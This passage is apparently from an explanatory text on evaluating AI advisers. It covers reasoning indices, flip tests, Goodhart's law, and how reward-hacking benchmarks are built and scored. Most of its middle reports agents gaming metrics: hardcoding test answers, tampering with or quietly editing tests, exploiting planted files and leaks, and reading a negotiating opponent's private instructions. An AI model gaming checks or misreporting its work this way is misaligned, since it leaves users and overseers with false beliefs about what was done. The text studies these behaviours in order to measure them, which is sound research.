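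The estimate is also worthless if the formula does not describe the AI's behaviour. Helzner (2026) warns in *AI Decision Evaluation* that fitting a model always produces a number, even when the model is poor. Suppose an AI can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either of two urns, one half red and half black, the other an unknown mixture of the two. It always chooses the known urn, whether it bets on red or black. No single probability explains this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. Fitting the model would probably count this consistent caution as random error and give a low $\alpha$. A tester can catch such cases by simulating choices from the fitted model and comparing them with the AI's real choices.

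Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns. He varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The evidence supported a structured effect on $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task, but not in the other two. He presents this as a demonstration of the method and does not rank the two models.

A single $\alpha$ can also hide which departures are costly. An adviser on claims might waver between options whose expected costs differ by a few francs, while another might handle routine claims perfectly but ignore a 1% chance of a million-franc loss, an expected cost of 10,000 francs. The second is far more dangerous even though the first may look more erratic, so testers should also check where the departures occur.

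### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench's competence questions (20%) into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the estimated ceiling for the index is

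$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

There appear to be no newer scores as of early October 2026. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

The index seems to measure something slightly different from general ability, since Claude Fable 5 leads Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this one. The weights are a matter of judgement. A model that loses 10 points on ACCoRD can offset this by gaining 3.3 on LMCA, and a hospital might not accept that exchange. A fifth of the weight goes to DTBench, which barely separates the best models. The three scores are more informative separately than combined. Independent checks would also help, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, and researchers have to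 request access to LMCA.

### Tests of epistemic virtue

Testers can detect some faults in an adviser even when nobody knows the right advice. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of tests for "epistemic virtues", including calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. In a flip test, the tester changes only which company or ideology is associated with a position. If the hospital's AI recommends a scheduling system more warmly when the system is attributed to the AI's own developer, the AI is probably biased. A similar test swaps the user's apparent opinion to see whether the AI simply agrees with it.

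Flip tests are a form of counterfactual sensitivity test, and as with other such tests, the tester must decide which details are irrelevant. A developer's name can carry real information, such as a record of reliable products. The tester therefore needs to supply that record in both versions or use invented companies.

Forethought also proposes a "pedantic mode", in which an AI must avoid statements that a careful reader could take to be false. A grader would extract every claim that such a reader might attribute to the AI and check each against sources. These checks could verify the facts behind the advice on the scanning centre, but not the recommendation itself.

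The proposed clarity test would penalise hedging that hides what the AI is committed to. Used alone, it could push the AI towards false confidence, so it should let the AI state a probability such as 60% without losing marks. Forethought suggests changing evaluation methods from time to time to make it harder for developers to raise scores without improving the virtues they are meant to measure.

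## Goodhart robustness: serving the goal when the proxy is easier

Developers can raise a test score without improving what the test measures, and an AI adviser can similarly improve a user's metric without serving the user's goal. For example, a clinic might want more patients scanned but ask its AI to lower the recorded no-show rate, which is only a proxy for that goal. An AI with Goodhart robustness keeps serving the goal even when the proxy is easier to improve. The opposite is reward hacking, which means improving the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

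The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which could occur in the clinic:

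| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors in the score. | The AI tries 50 reminder texts on a few patients each and picks the most successful, which did well partly by chance. |
| Extremal | The old relationship no longer holds at extreme values of the proxy. | Two reminders work better than one, so the AI sends ten, and patients block the clinic's number. |
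| Causal | Acting on the proxy does not move the goal. | Patients who confirm usually come, so the AI presses everyone to confirm. Confirmations rise and attendance does not. |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims manipulates the proxy. | Managers reward the AI for a low no-show rate, and it refuses to book unreliable patients. |

In the causal variant, the proxy stops tracking the goal because the person relying on it acts on it. The managers would be making a causal mistake if they turned unreliable patients away themselves, believing that this would fill the scanner. One adversarial form is the cobra effect, named after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

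*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal variant with AI-graded answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, a grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial effects were not expected in the paper's experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, but many newer models are capable of them.

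### What selection does to the best score

The regressional variant has a simple mathematical form. Let $G$ be the true value of a reminder text, and let its score be

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, independent of $G$. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. For a text that scores $m$, the expected true value and the expected noise have to add up to the score:

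$$E[G \mid M = m] + E[\varepsilon \mid M = m] = m$$

Since $G$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, the two expectations are equal, and each is $m/2$. A text with a score of 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5. If the variances differ, the formula for normal distributions is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,m$$

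This is a mild failure. When all the scores are equally noisy, the text with the highest score is still the best choice, though it will work less well than staff expect. The remedy is to choose by the expected true value that the formula gives, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) sums up as "just use Bayes". This matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a second text scores only 2, but the AI tried it on four times as many patients, so its noise has a quarter of the variance. Its expected true value is $2/1.25 = 1.6$, and the AI should prefer it to the text that scored 3.

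*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that this variant is unavoidable error and not what the law is about. That seems fair for normally distributed noise, but *On Goodhart's law* shows that the result can be much worse when the noise has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning it produces extreme values more often. The proxy and the goal can then be negatively correlated among the top scores. As a cruder case, suppose an AI compares 10,000 scheduling plans, and a software fault adds hundreds of points to the scores of ten of them at random. Those ten will lead the ranking, but their true value will average about zero, so choosing among them is no better than choosing at random from the whole list.

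### Measuring the gap

To test for these failures, researchers give the AI a visible proxy and keep a second measure, closer to the real goal, hidden. In the earlier model of 1,000 patients, 50% of the high-risk half and 10% of the others miss their scans if nobody phones them. Four policies would then have these results, if nobody else takes the empty slots:

| Policy | Recorded attendance (visible) | Share of all 1,000 patients scanned (hidden) | Gap |
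|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Phone everyone | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Persuade half of those who would miss to cancel early | 82.4% | 70% | 12.4 points |
| Refuse the high-risk half | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

An AI that maximises recorded attendance will refuse the high-risk patients, and the clinic will scan 325 fewer people than if it had phoned everyone.

The hidden measure is also a proxy, though a better one. If 500 reliable patients were waiting for the slots, refusing the high-risk half would raise the number of scans to 900, the best result of all, but it might also leave the sickest patients without a scan. A tester therefore has to decide what the clinic wants before calling any policy a hack.

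Testers usually report two numbers over $n$ runs, where $V_i$ is the visible score of run $i$ and $H_i$ the hidden one:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(V_i - H_i) \qquad \text{exploit rate} = \frac{\text{runs that used an exploit}}{n}$$

Hidden tests do not reliably identify reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, with some of the tests for each problem visible and up to ten hidden. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers found reward hacking in only seven of them. Three others were rough heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics passed the hidden tests without fully solving their problems, and one agent tampered with the test program although its solution was correct.

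### Shortcuts planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to write programs that make predictions from tables of invented data. The agents could see their scores on a public test set but not on a hidden one. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public set. In the first, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. A clinic's no-show model has the same weakness if the clinic tests it only on patients whose earlier visits were in its training data. In the second task, the public test contained near copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were random, so the right response was to report that there was nothing to predict.

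Two AI judges, which also saw the hidden scores, classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs included a warning against relying on duplicates, overlaps and similar leaks:

| Agent | Hacking without the warning | Hacking with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
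| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the overall rate by 6.2 points, with GPT-5.4 accounting for most of the drop. Also requiring agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference.

The average also combines very different rates across tasks. The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs on the first task and 72.5% on the second, but only 16.3% on the third, the coin tosses. Agents often read the forbidden public answers on the coin-toss task, but the judges did not count this as hacking if the submitted program did not use them.

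A third judge, from a company whose models were not among the agents, classed 59.5% of runs as hacking, so favouritism probably does not explain the result. The median gap in prediction error was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the rest. This difference does not independently confirm the judges' classifications, because they had seen the hidden scores.

### Other ways to catch an exploit

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and plants in it the solution or a copy of the game's code with a known bug. A program, rather than a judge, records whether the model opens the solution or exploits the bug. In two-player games, the files contain the opponent's instructions, which the model can read or add to.

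*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating those instructions.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), agents clean data, search logs or speed up programs over several steps. The tasks can be solved honestly, but agents can also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using files not meant for them. Thaman scores correctness and integrity separately. This is useful because Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but Opus never used an exploit and o3 did so 11.8% of the time.

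*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small maps from 2017, into text. The agent sees one reward, while a hidden one measures what the designers wanted. In the boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows around a circuit, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Its hidden score was slightly higher than its visible one (12.7 against 9.4), so the difference between them would not have revealed this behavior. The two rewards use somewhat different scales, so that difference means little here.

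| Test | How testers recognise an exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | AI judges with access to hidden scores | 57.1% of runs |
| Roth and colleagues | A program that watches the planted files and bugs | 17.2% of three-game runs, averaged over 12 models and four kinds of exploit |
| Zhong and colleagues | Any pass on an impossible test | GPT-5: 2.9% on short coding problems, 76% on larger software tasks |
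| Gabor and colleagues | Hidden tests, AI judges, detection of edited test files, human review | OpenAI's Codex agent: hardcoded answers on 0.7% of clear problems and 44.4% of ambiguous ones |
| Thaman | Fixed rules applied to the log of each run | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Comparison of visible and hidden rewards | No single rate |

These rates are not comparable because the tests create different opportunities and incentives to hack, and count hacking differently. A run of three games gives a model three chances to misbehave, while an impossible task gives an honest agent no way to succeed. The ranking of models also changes between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked more than three times as often as Kimi K2.5 in the test by Prasad and colleagues, but half as often in the one by Roth and colleagues. Reward hacking does not seem to be one general tendency that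 a single benchmark could measure.

Across the studies, exploits become more common as honest work becomes harder. Thaman made the tasks more laborious without adding shortcuts, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be reliable by itself, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Roth and colleagues found the same when they made their puzzles harder. The absence of exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on harder ones.

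This pattern could also inflate the "hack-free win rate" that Roth and colleagues report, which counts only games without an exploit. If models cheat mostly when a game is hard, the remaining games are easier than average, so the rate overstates the models' skill.

### When the instruction is ambiguous

Some of what these evaluations count as hacking may be a reasonable response to a bad instruction. On nine of the problems that Gabor and colleagues used, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several correct answers, so an agent could solve the problem properly and still fail. Codex hardcoded the expected answers on four of these nine, compared with one in 145 clear problems. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

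Prompt wording also had a large effect in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. When the prompt told GPT-5 to implement the specification and pass all the tests, it cheated on 92% of one set of impossible problems. A stricter prompt, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test, reduced this to 1%. The effect was much smaller on the larger software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under the strict prompt and 66% under a looser one.

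On those larger tasks, letting agents hand a faulty task over to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Without that option, the agents had to keep submitting attempts, so the test probably measured in part how they behave when they have no good way to object. A benchmark that leaves out the option to turn to a person can misjudge an agent, as in the example of the hospital robot that can ask a nurse.

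Gabor and colleagues go further and say that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even against instructions. A programmer might well agree, but only if the agent mentions the change. An agent that quietly edits a test and reports success leaves its user with a false belief about the software.

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. Because no request can list every exception, the essay would judge the AI against what a reasonable person would have understood the request to mean. An AI can fail by following the literal request but missing its purpose, as when it lowers the no-show rate for scans by refusing patients. It can also achieve what the user wanted by unacceptable means, such as filling the scanner by falsely telling patients that they will lose their insurance. A count of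 completed scans would reward this deception, although it would detect the problem with refusing patients.

Reasonable people can disagree about what a request means. If a clinic's funding depends on its recorded no-show rate, a manager who asks the AI to lower that rate may want the recorded figure itself lowered. Testers can ask several people what each request means before the test begins and report the disputed ones separately, as Gabor and colleagues did with their ambiguous problems.

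### Shortcuts that look allowed

A clear goal may not make clear which methods are allowed. The basic instructions in Prasad and colleagues' test told agents to get the lowest possible error. They banned using the public answers directly, but not looking up a returning user in the training data. A data scientist might also do this, and would be right to if the program were going to serve those same users. The judges' definition of hacking also included ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on a flawed proxy. The 60.2% rate without the warning is therefore evidence of poor Goodhart robustness but not necessarily of cheating, although the 54.0% rate with the warning is harder to excuse.

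Roth and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their main prompts do not say whether the model may open other files, and a model might open one out of curiosity. When the prompts explicitly prohibited hacking, hacking rates fell but did not reach zero. They take repetition as a sign of intent, because a model that had exploited a game once nearly always did so again in later games. Repetition rules out accidents, but a model that believed the shortcut was legitimate would also repeat it.

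The models' written reasoning is some evidence of what they thought was allowed. Among models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits, often that the shortcut was an efficient way to do the job. In Prasad and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its method in 34.7% of its hacked runs but submitted the result anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% of its hacked runs and usually described the shortcut as a success. Such statements may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

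Testers can distinguish misunderstanding from disobedience by running the same task in three versions, with the shortcut unmentioned, forbidden or permitted. The clinic loses the same number of scans either way, but a clearer instruction fixes only misunderstanding.

### When the model recognises the bait

A model may avoid a shortcut because it suspects a test. A file containing the answer to a word puzzle would be odd to find by accident, so a model that avoids it might behave differently in real work. Çağatan and Zhao left the purpose of each gridworld out of their prompts so that models would not recognise a famous safety test and imitate the right behaviour. Thaman's prompts do not mention evaluation, but the study did not examine whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested.

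A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also take the exercise for a puzzle and think the planted file is part of the solution. Suspicion could therefore lower or raise exploit rates, which leaves both low and high rates open to doubt. This makes one result from Roth and colleagues hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under greater pressure to win, which in the extreme version included a threat of replacement. Perhaps such threats make a test more obvious, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

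The paired edits used for counterfactual sensitivity could help here. A tester would keep the shortcut, change only the details that reveal that it is a test, and see whether the model exploits the shortcut more often.

### When the model cannot cheat

Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest hacking rate in Prasad and colleagues' test, 20.8% overall, but 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8%. A model will appear honest if it is too weak to find a shortcut or gives up before looking for one.

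One of the gridworlds tests whether an agent resists being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

A model that lacks the ability to do a task can also look as if it is hacking. In a gridworld with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini took a forbidden shortcut and got a visible score of 28 and a hidden score of 13. But Çağatan and Zhao found that the models took this route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the absence would presumably have taken the longer route when watched, so the models may not have understood the hazard. A model could also appear to hack because it wasn't told the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. It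 still did worse than the Thinking version, which scored 48 without being told.

Evaluators can measure an agent's skill at finding shortcuts separately from its willingness to use them by telling it that the shortcut is allowed. If an agent uses the shortcut in 40% of runs when told this and in 20% otherwise, it exploits about half of the opportunities it can handle. If it never succeeds even when told the shortcut is allowed, its not using the shortcut in other runs is not evidence of restraint.

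More training on the visible reward is unlikely to fix these failures. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models this way, the models' visible scores rose, but their hidden scores stayed flat or fell. The models were competent enough to find a fairly rewarding strategy early and stopped exploring before they found the one the designers wanted. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, had the same problem.

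### Beyond code

Most of these tests involve programming or data analysis, probably because a program can check the results. ACED's simulated greenhouses and hospital wards, which include a misleading control, are closer to practical advice. Roth and colleagues also include auctions and negotiations over cars, jobs and supplier discounts. Across their two-player games, models read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of runs and tried to alter them in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read them in 60% of runs. If an AI bargaining for the clinic read a seller's private instructions, a test that scored only the price would probably count this as good advocacy.

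Schneier on Security calls for separate tests in law, medicine and finance, where a reasonable person would notice different problems. A test of policy advice could use the clinic's table. The tester would give the AI the records, ask it to reduce missed appointments, and compute how its recommendation affects both attendance and scans. Some versions could include a waiting list of reliable patients, or state that the clinic must serve everyone, so that the right policy changes with the facts.

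The essay also recommends weighting each failure by the harm it would do, and testing the same model inside software that gives it more or less freedom to act. It warns that a model could get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions. In the clinic test, an adviser that recommended doing nothing would have a gap of zero, even though phoning everyone would have led to 75 more patients being scanned.

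## How a benchmark family is built

The builders of a test must make three decisions to turn the clinic's table into something others can use: what counts as failure, where the right answers come from and how much of a score could be luck. The example here is a small benchmark family for one property, causal prediction. It tests whether an AI can tell a clinic when phoning its patients would help.

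### What a high score would mean

Builders should start by writing down the claim that a high score is meant to support. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) gives an example of a claim that is broader than the score supports. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.5's 87% on GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so the score shows that the model can pick the right answer to hard science questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model can write a research paper.

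The claim for the clinic family is narrower, namely that the AI can tell from a clinic's past records whether phoning all the patients would save more than it costs. An AI lacks this ability if it mistakes the difference between phoned and unphoned patients for the effect of the calls, or if it gives firm advice when the records cannot show that effect. A high score would not show that staff would follow the advice, or that the AI could find the right figures in a hospital database.

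### Where the right answers come from

| Source of the answer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation from a known model | Exact answers to any number of items | Real clinics may not resemble the model |
| A later event | The answer comes from the real world | It takes time, and a single outcome may be luck |
| A randomised trial | It measures what a real intervention did | It is expensive and gives averages, not answers for individual patients |
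| Expert judgement | It covers questions that nothing else can settle | Experts can share the same mistake |

A computed answer can still be wrong if the question was set up badly. Epoch AI makes this point about a set of 68 mathematical problems for which a program checks every proof. The check is sound only if each problem's formal version matches the original, and an AI wrote 18 of the formal versions.

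Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* relies on experts. Its 40 tasks come from 26 cases in drug development where people reasoned badly, and three AI models grade the answers using detailed rubrics. One task asks whether cancer patients should get immunotherapy earlier in the day. One of the 31 points a good answer should include is that patients who live near the hospital tend to get the earlier slots and may do better for reasons other than the time of treatment. Elicit's own research agent scored 76.6%, and two general models scored 68.7% and 66.3%.

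Elicit had not published the benchmark when it announced this result, so outsiders could not check the result. If every case involves bad reasoning, an adviser that objects to everything may score well, so the benchmark should include some sound proposals.

The clinic family uses computed answers because it needs hundreds of items and an exact effect for each. Its builders could also check whether an AI that does well on invented clinics predicts the results of real trials. But a trial like the one in Zurich, which had a margin of error of about six percentage points, would be a weak check.

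### Writing and pairing the items

The generator is a program that creates fictional clinics. For each one, it draws the share of high-risk patients, how often each group misses scans with and without a call, how staff chose whom to phone, and what a call and an idle slot cost. It then calculates the right advice and writes the question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend generated tests like this over fixed lists of questions, partly because an AI may find the answers to a fixed list online.

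Each clinic appears in four versions, which the AI sees separately. The first clinic can use the figures from the earlier causal model, with 200 francs for an idle slot and 5 for a call:

| Version | Missed scans in the record | Average gain from phoning everyone | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High-risk: 50% without a call, 40% with one. Others: 10% and 5%. | 10 francs a patient | Phone |
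| Reordered | The same figures in a different order | 10 francs a patient | Phone |
| Weaker calls | High-risk: 50% and 49%. Others: 10% and 9%. | −3 francs a patient | Do not phone |
| Risk groups removed | 33% of phoned patients and 18% of the rest, with no risk groups | Unknown | Cannot tell |

In half of the clinics, the original record shows that calls are not worth their cost, and the edit makes them more effective instead.

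Small details can make the answer key wrong. The question has to include an instruction to use only these records, because otherwise the AI could reasonably advise phoning because reminders usually help. The records should cover tens of thousands of patients, since with fewer, "cannot tell" might be a sensible reply to a small difference. The generator should also reject clinics where the gain is close to zero, since rounding could change the answer.

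### Scores that a useless program can earn

The simplest scoring rule counts the right replies. A stricter one gives credit for a clinic only if all four replies are right. Before testing any AI, the builders should work out what programs with no understanding of the records would score:

| Policy | Right replies | Clinics with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "phone" | 37.5% | 0% |
| Always "do not phone" | 37.5% | 0% |
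| Always "cannot tell" | 25% | 0% |
| Pick one of the three replies at random | 33% | 1.2% |
| Advise phoning if phoned patients missed less often | 37.5% | 0% |
| Judge every effect correctly but never say "cannot tell" | 75% | 0% |

The AI in the last row reasons well about effects but never abstains, yet it gets the same zero as a program that always prints "phone". The stricter score therefore isn't enough by itself, and the builders should also report the results for each version.

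Comparing phoned with unphoned patients does badly here only because the builders designed the generator to make it fail. In half of the clinics, staff phone mostly risky patients, which makes calls look harmful. In the other half, they phone mostly reliable ones, which makes calls look helpful. The generator sets these habits independently of how well the calls work. Builders can look for shortcuts they haven't thought of by training a simple classifier on surface features, like the random forest that scored 87% on CLadder.

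If the AI must also estimate how much a call reduces missed scans, the baseline should be a program that always answers with the average reduction. Suppose the true reductions are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentage points. Always answering 5 would then be wrong by 2.5 points on average, so an average error of 2.4 would be almost no evidence that an AI can estimate the effect of a call.

Published benchmarks have failed such checks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

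### People, pilots and held-out items

A human baseline helps readers judge whether a score of 70% is good. The clinic benchmark's builders might test both appointment clerks and statisticians, because matching a clerk is a different achievement from matching a statistician. Both groups should get the same records as the AI, and a calculator if the AI can run code.

The definition of the human baseline matters too. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, which excludes those who tried but didn't finish. Human baselines are expensive, and some benchmarks have none. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models, names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

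The next step is a pilot with a few models. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking closely at odd results. If good agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. They also suggest an automatic solver that proves each task can be done. In the clinic family, the solver should get only the text that the AI gets. If it needs a number from the generator that is missing from the question, the item is broken.

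The builders then publish some items as examples and keep the rest as a held-out set. The held-out set should include kinds of clinic that the public set lacks, such as one that phones people on alternate days. If it only put new numbers in the same stories, a model could do well by learning the generator's patterns from the public set. Whether the held-out set can stay secret and when to replace it are separate problems.

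### How much of a score is chance

Suppose the test has 100 clinics in four versions each, and an AI gets 70% of the 400 replies right. The standard error is the typical gap between this score and the one the AI would get on an endless supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for items marked right or wrong:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} = 0.023$$

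The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%.

But this assumes 400 unrelated items, and an AI that misunderstands one clinic will probably get several of its versions wrong. If related items come in groups of $m$ and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the test contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

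unrelated items. With four versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 items are worth 160 and the standard error is 3.6 points. If the four results always agree, the items are worth only 100 and the standard error is 4.6 points.

Miller found an even larger difference on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Its remedy for related items is to resample each question together with all its paraphrases when estimating the error. The clinic's builders should likewise resample whole clinics.

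Asking the same question several times makes the score more precise, up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, averaging two answers to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Once the answers are reasonably stable, it is better to add clinics than more repeats.

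Builders should give two AIs the same items and compare their answers item by item. Suppose one AI scores 70% and the other 74%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the four-point difference has a standard error of 3.2 points and could easily be chance. But if the higher-scoring AI alone was right on 30 items and the other alone was right on 14, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the difference is probably real. Both standard errors ignore the grouping into clinics, and accounting for it would usually make them larger.

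### What the AI's advice changed

A good score on invented clinics does not show that the advice would get more real patients scanned. The most direct test is the experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which randomises whether the person deciding sees the AI's recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The patient doesn't know which cases had a recommendation, so the advice can affect the outcome only through the staff's decisions.

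Such trials need many patients. If the advice changes one decision in ten, and each change raises that patient's chance of attending by 7.5 points, attendance rises by only 0.75 points overall. Detecting that increase would take about 100 times as many patients as detecting the effect of the calls.

A cheaper method reuses old decisions, provided the clinic made them partly at random and recorded the chances. To estimate attendance if staff had followed the AI's advice, keep only the patients for whom the advice matches what happened, and divide each outcome by the chance of the action taken:

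| Patient | What the clinic did | Chance of doing that | AI's advice | Attended? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phoned | 80% | Phone | Yes | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | Phoned | 50% | Phone | No | 0 |
| 3 | Did not phone | 50% | Phone | Yes | 0, because the advice differs |
| 4 | Did not phone | 80% | Do not phone | Yes | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

The estimate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. Four patients are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for 40,000. As *Taming the Monster* (2014) writes it, with $a_i$ for the action taken, $p_i$ for its chance, $r_i$ for the result and $\pi(x_i)$ for the new advice,

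$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i) = a_i\}}{p_i}$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the advice matches the action and zero otherwise. Dividing by the chance makes up for similar patients who were treated differently. For every four patients like the first whom the clinic phoned, it left about one alone, so each phoned patient has to stand for 1.25. On average the estimate is exactly right.

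The method fails for actions that the clinic never took. If staff never phoned patients over 80, no weighting can show how calls would affect them. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) suggests ensuring in advance that every action has at least a small chance of being chosen. Very small chances can also distort the estimate. If the fourth patient had only a 10% chance of being left alone, she would count as ten patients and the estimated attendance would be 281%. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) recommends combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The weights then only have to correct the model's errors, which usually makes the estimate steadier.

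Most clinics have no record of how likely each decision was, because staff decide for themselves. Analysts can estimate these probabilities from the records, but staff's unrecorded hunches about patients would bias the result, as in the earlier example. Reweighting also estimates what would happen if staff always followed the advice, so if they often ignore it, only the experiment that randomly hides the advice can measure its actual effect.

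### Defects in published benchmarks

Benchmarks can contain errors even when their builders are careful. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software settings, and report contradictions. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task required the AI to list chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grading program checked for drug names.

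A second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already found 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of these problems exactly, and the best single model identified 13. The models also flagged a problem the experts had missed, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples. The whole audit cost less than $15.

However, the models produced 383 reports in total, including duplicates, and many described minor or debatable issues. Tu and colleagues say that experts still have to review the findings. At this price the clinic's builders have little reason to skip such an audit, but they should not change the answer key just because a model flags a problem with it.

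FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, had even more errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a second-hand summary, scores rose but the ranking of models changed little. If so, the faulty version was still useful for choosing between models, but it was misleading about how much mathematics they could do.

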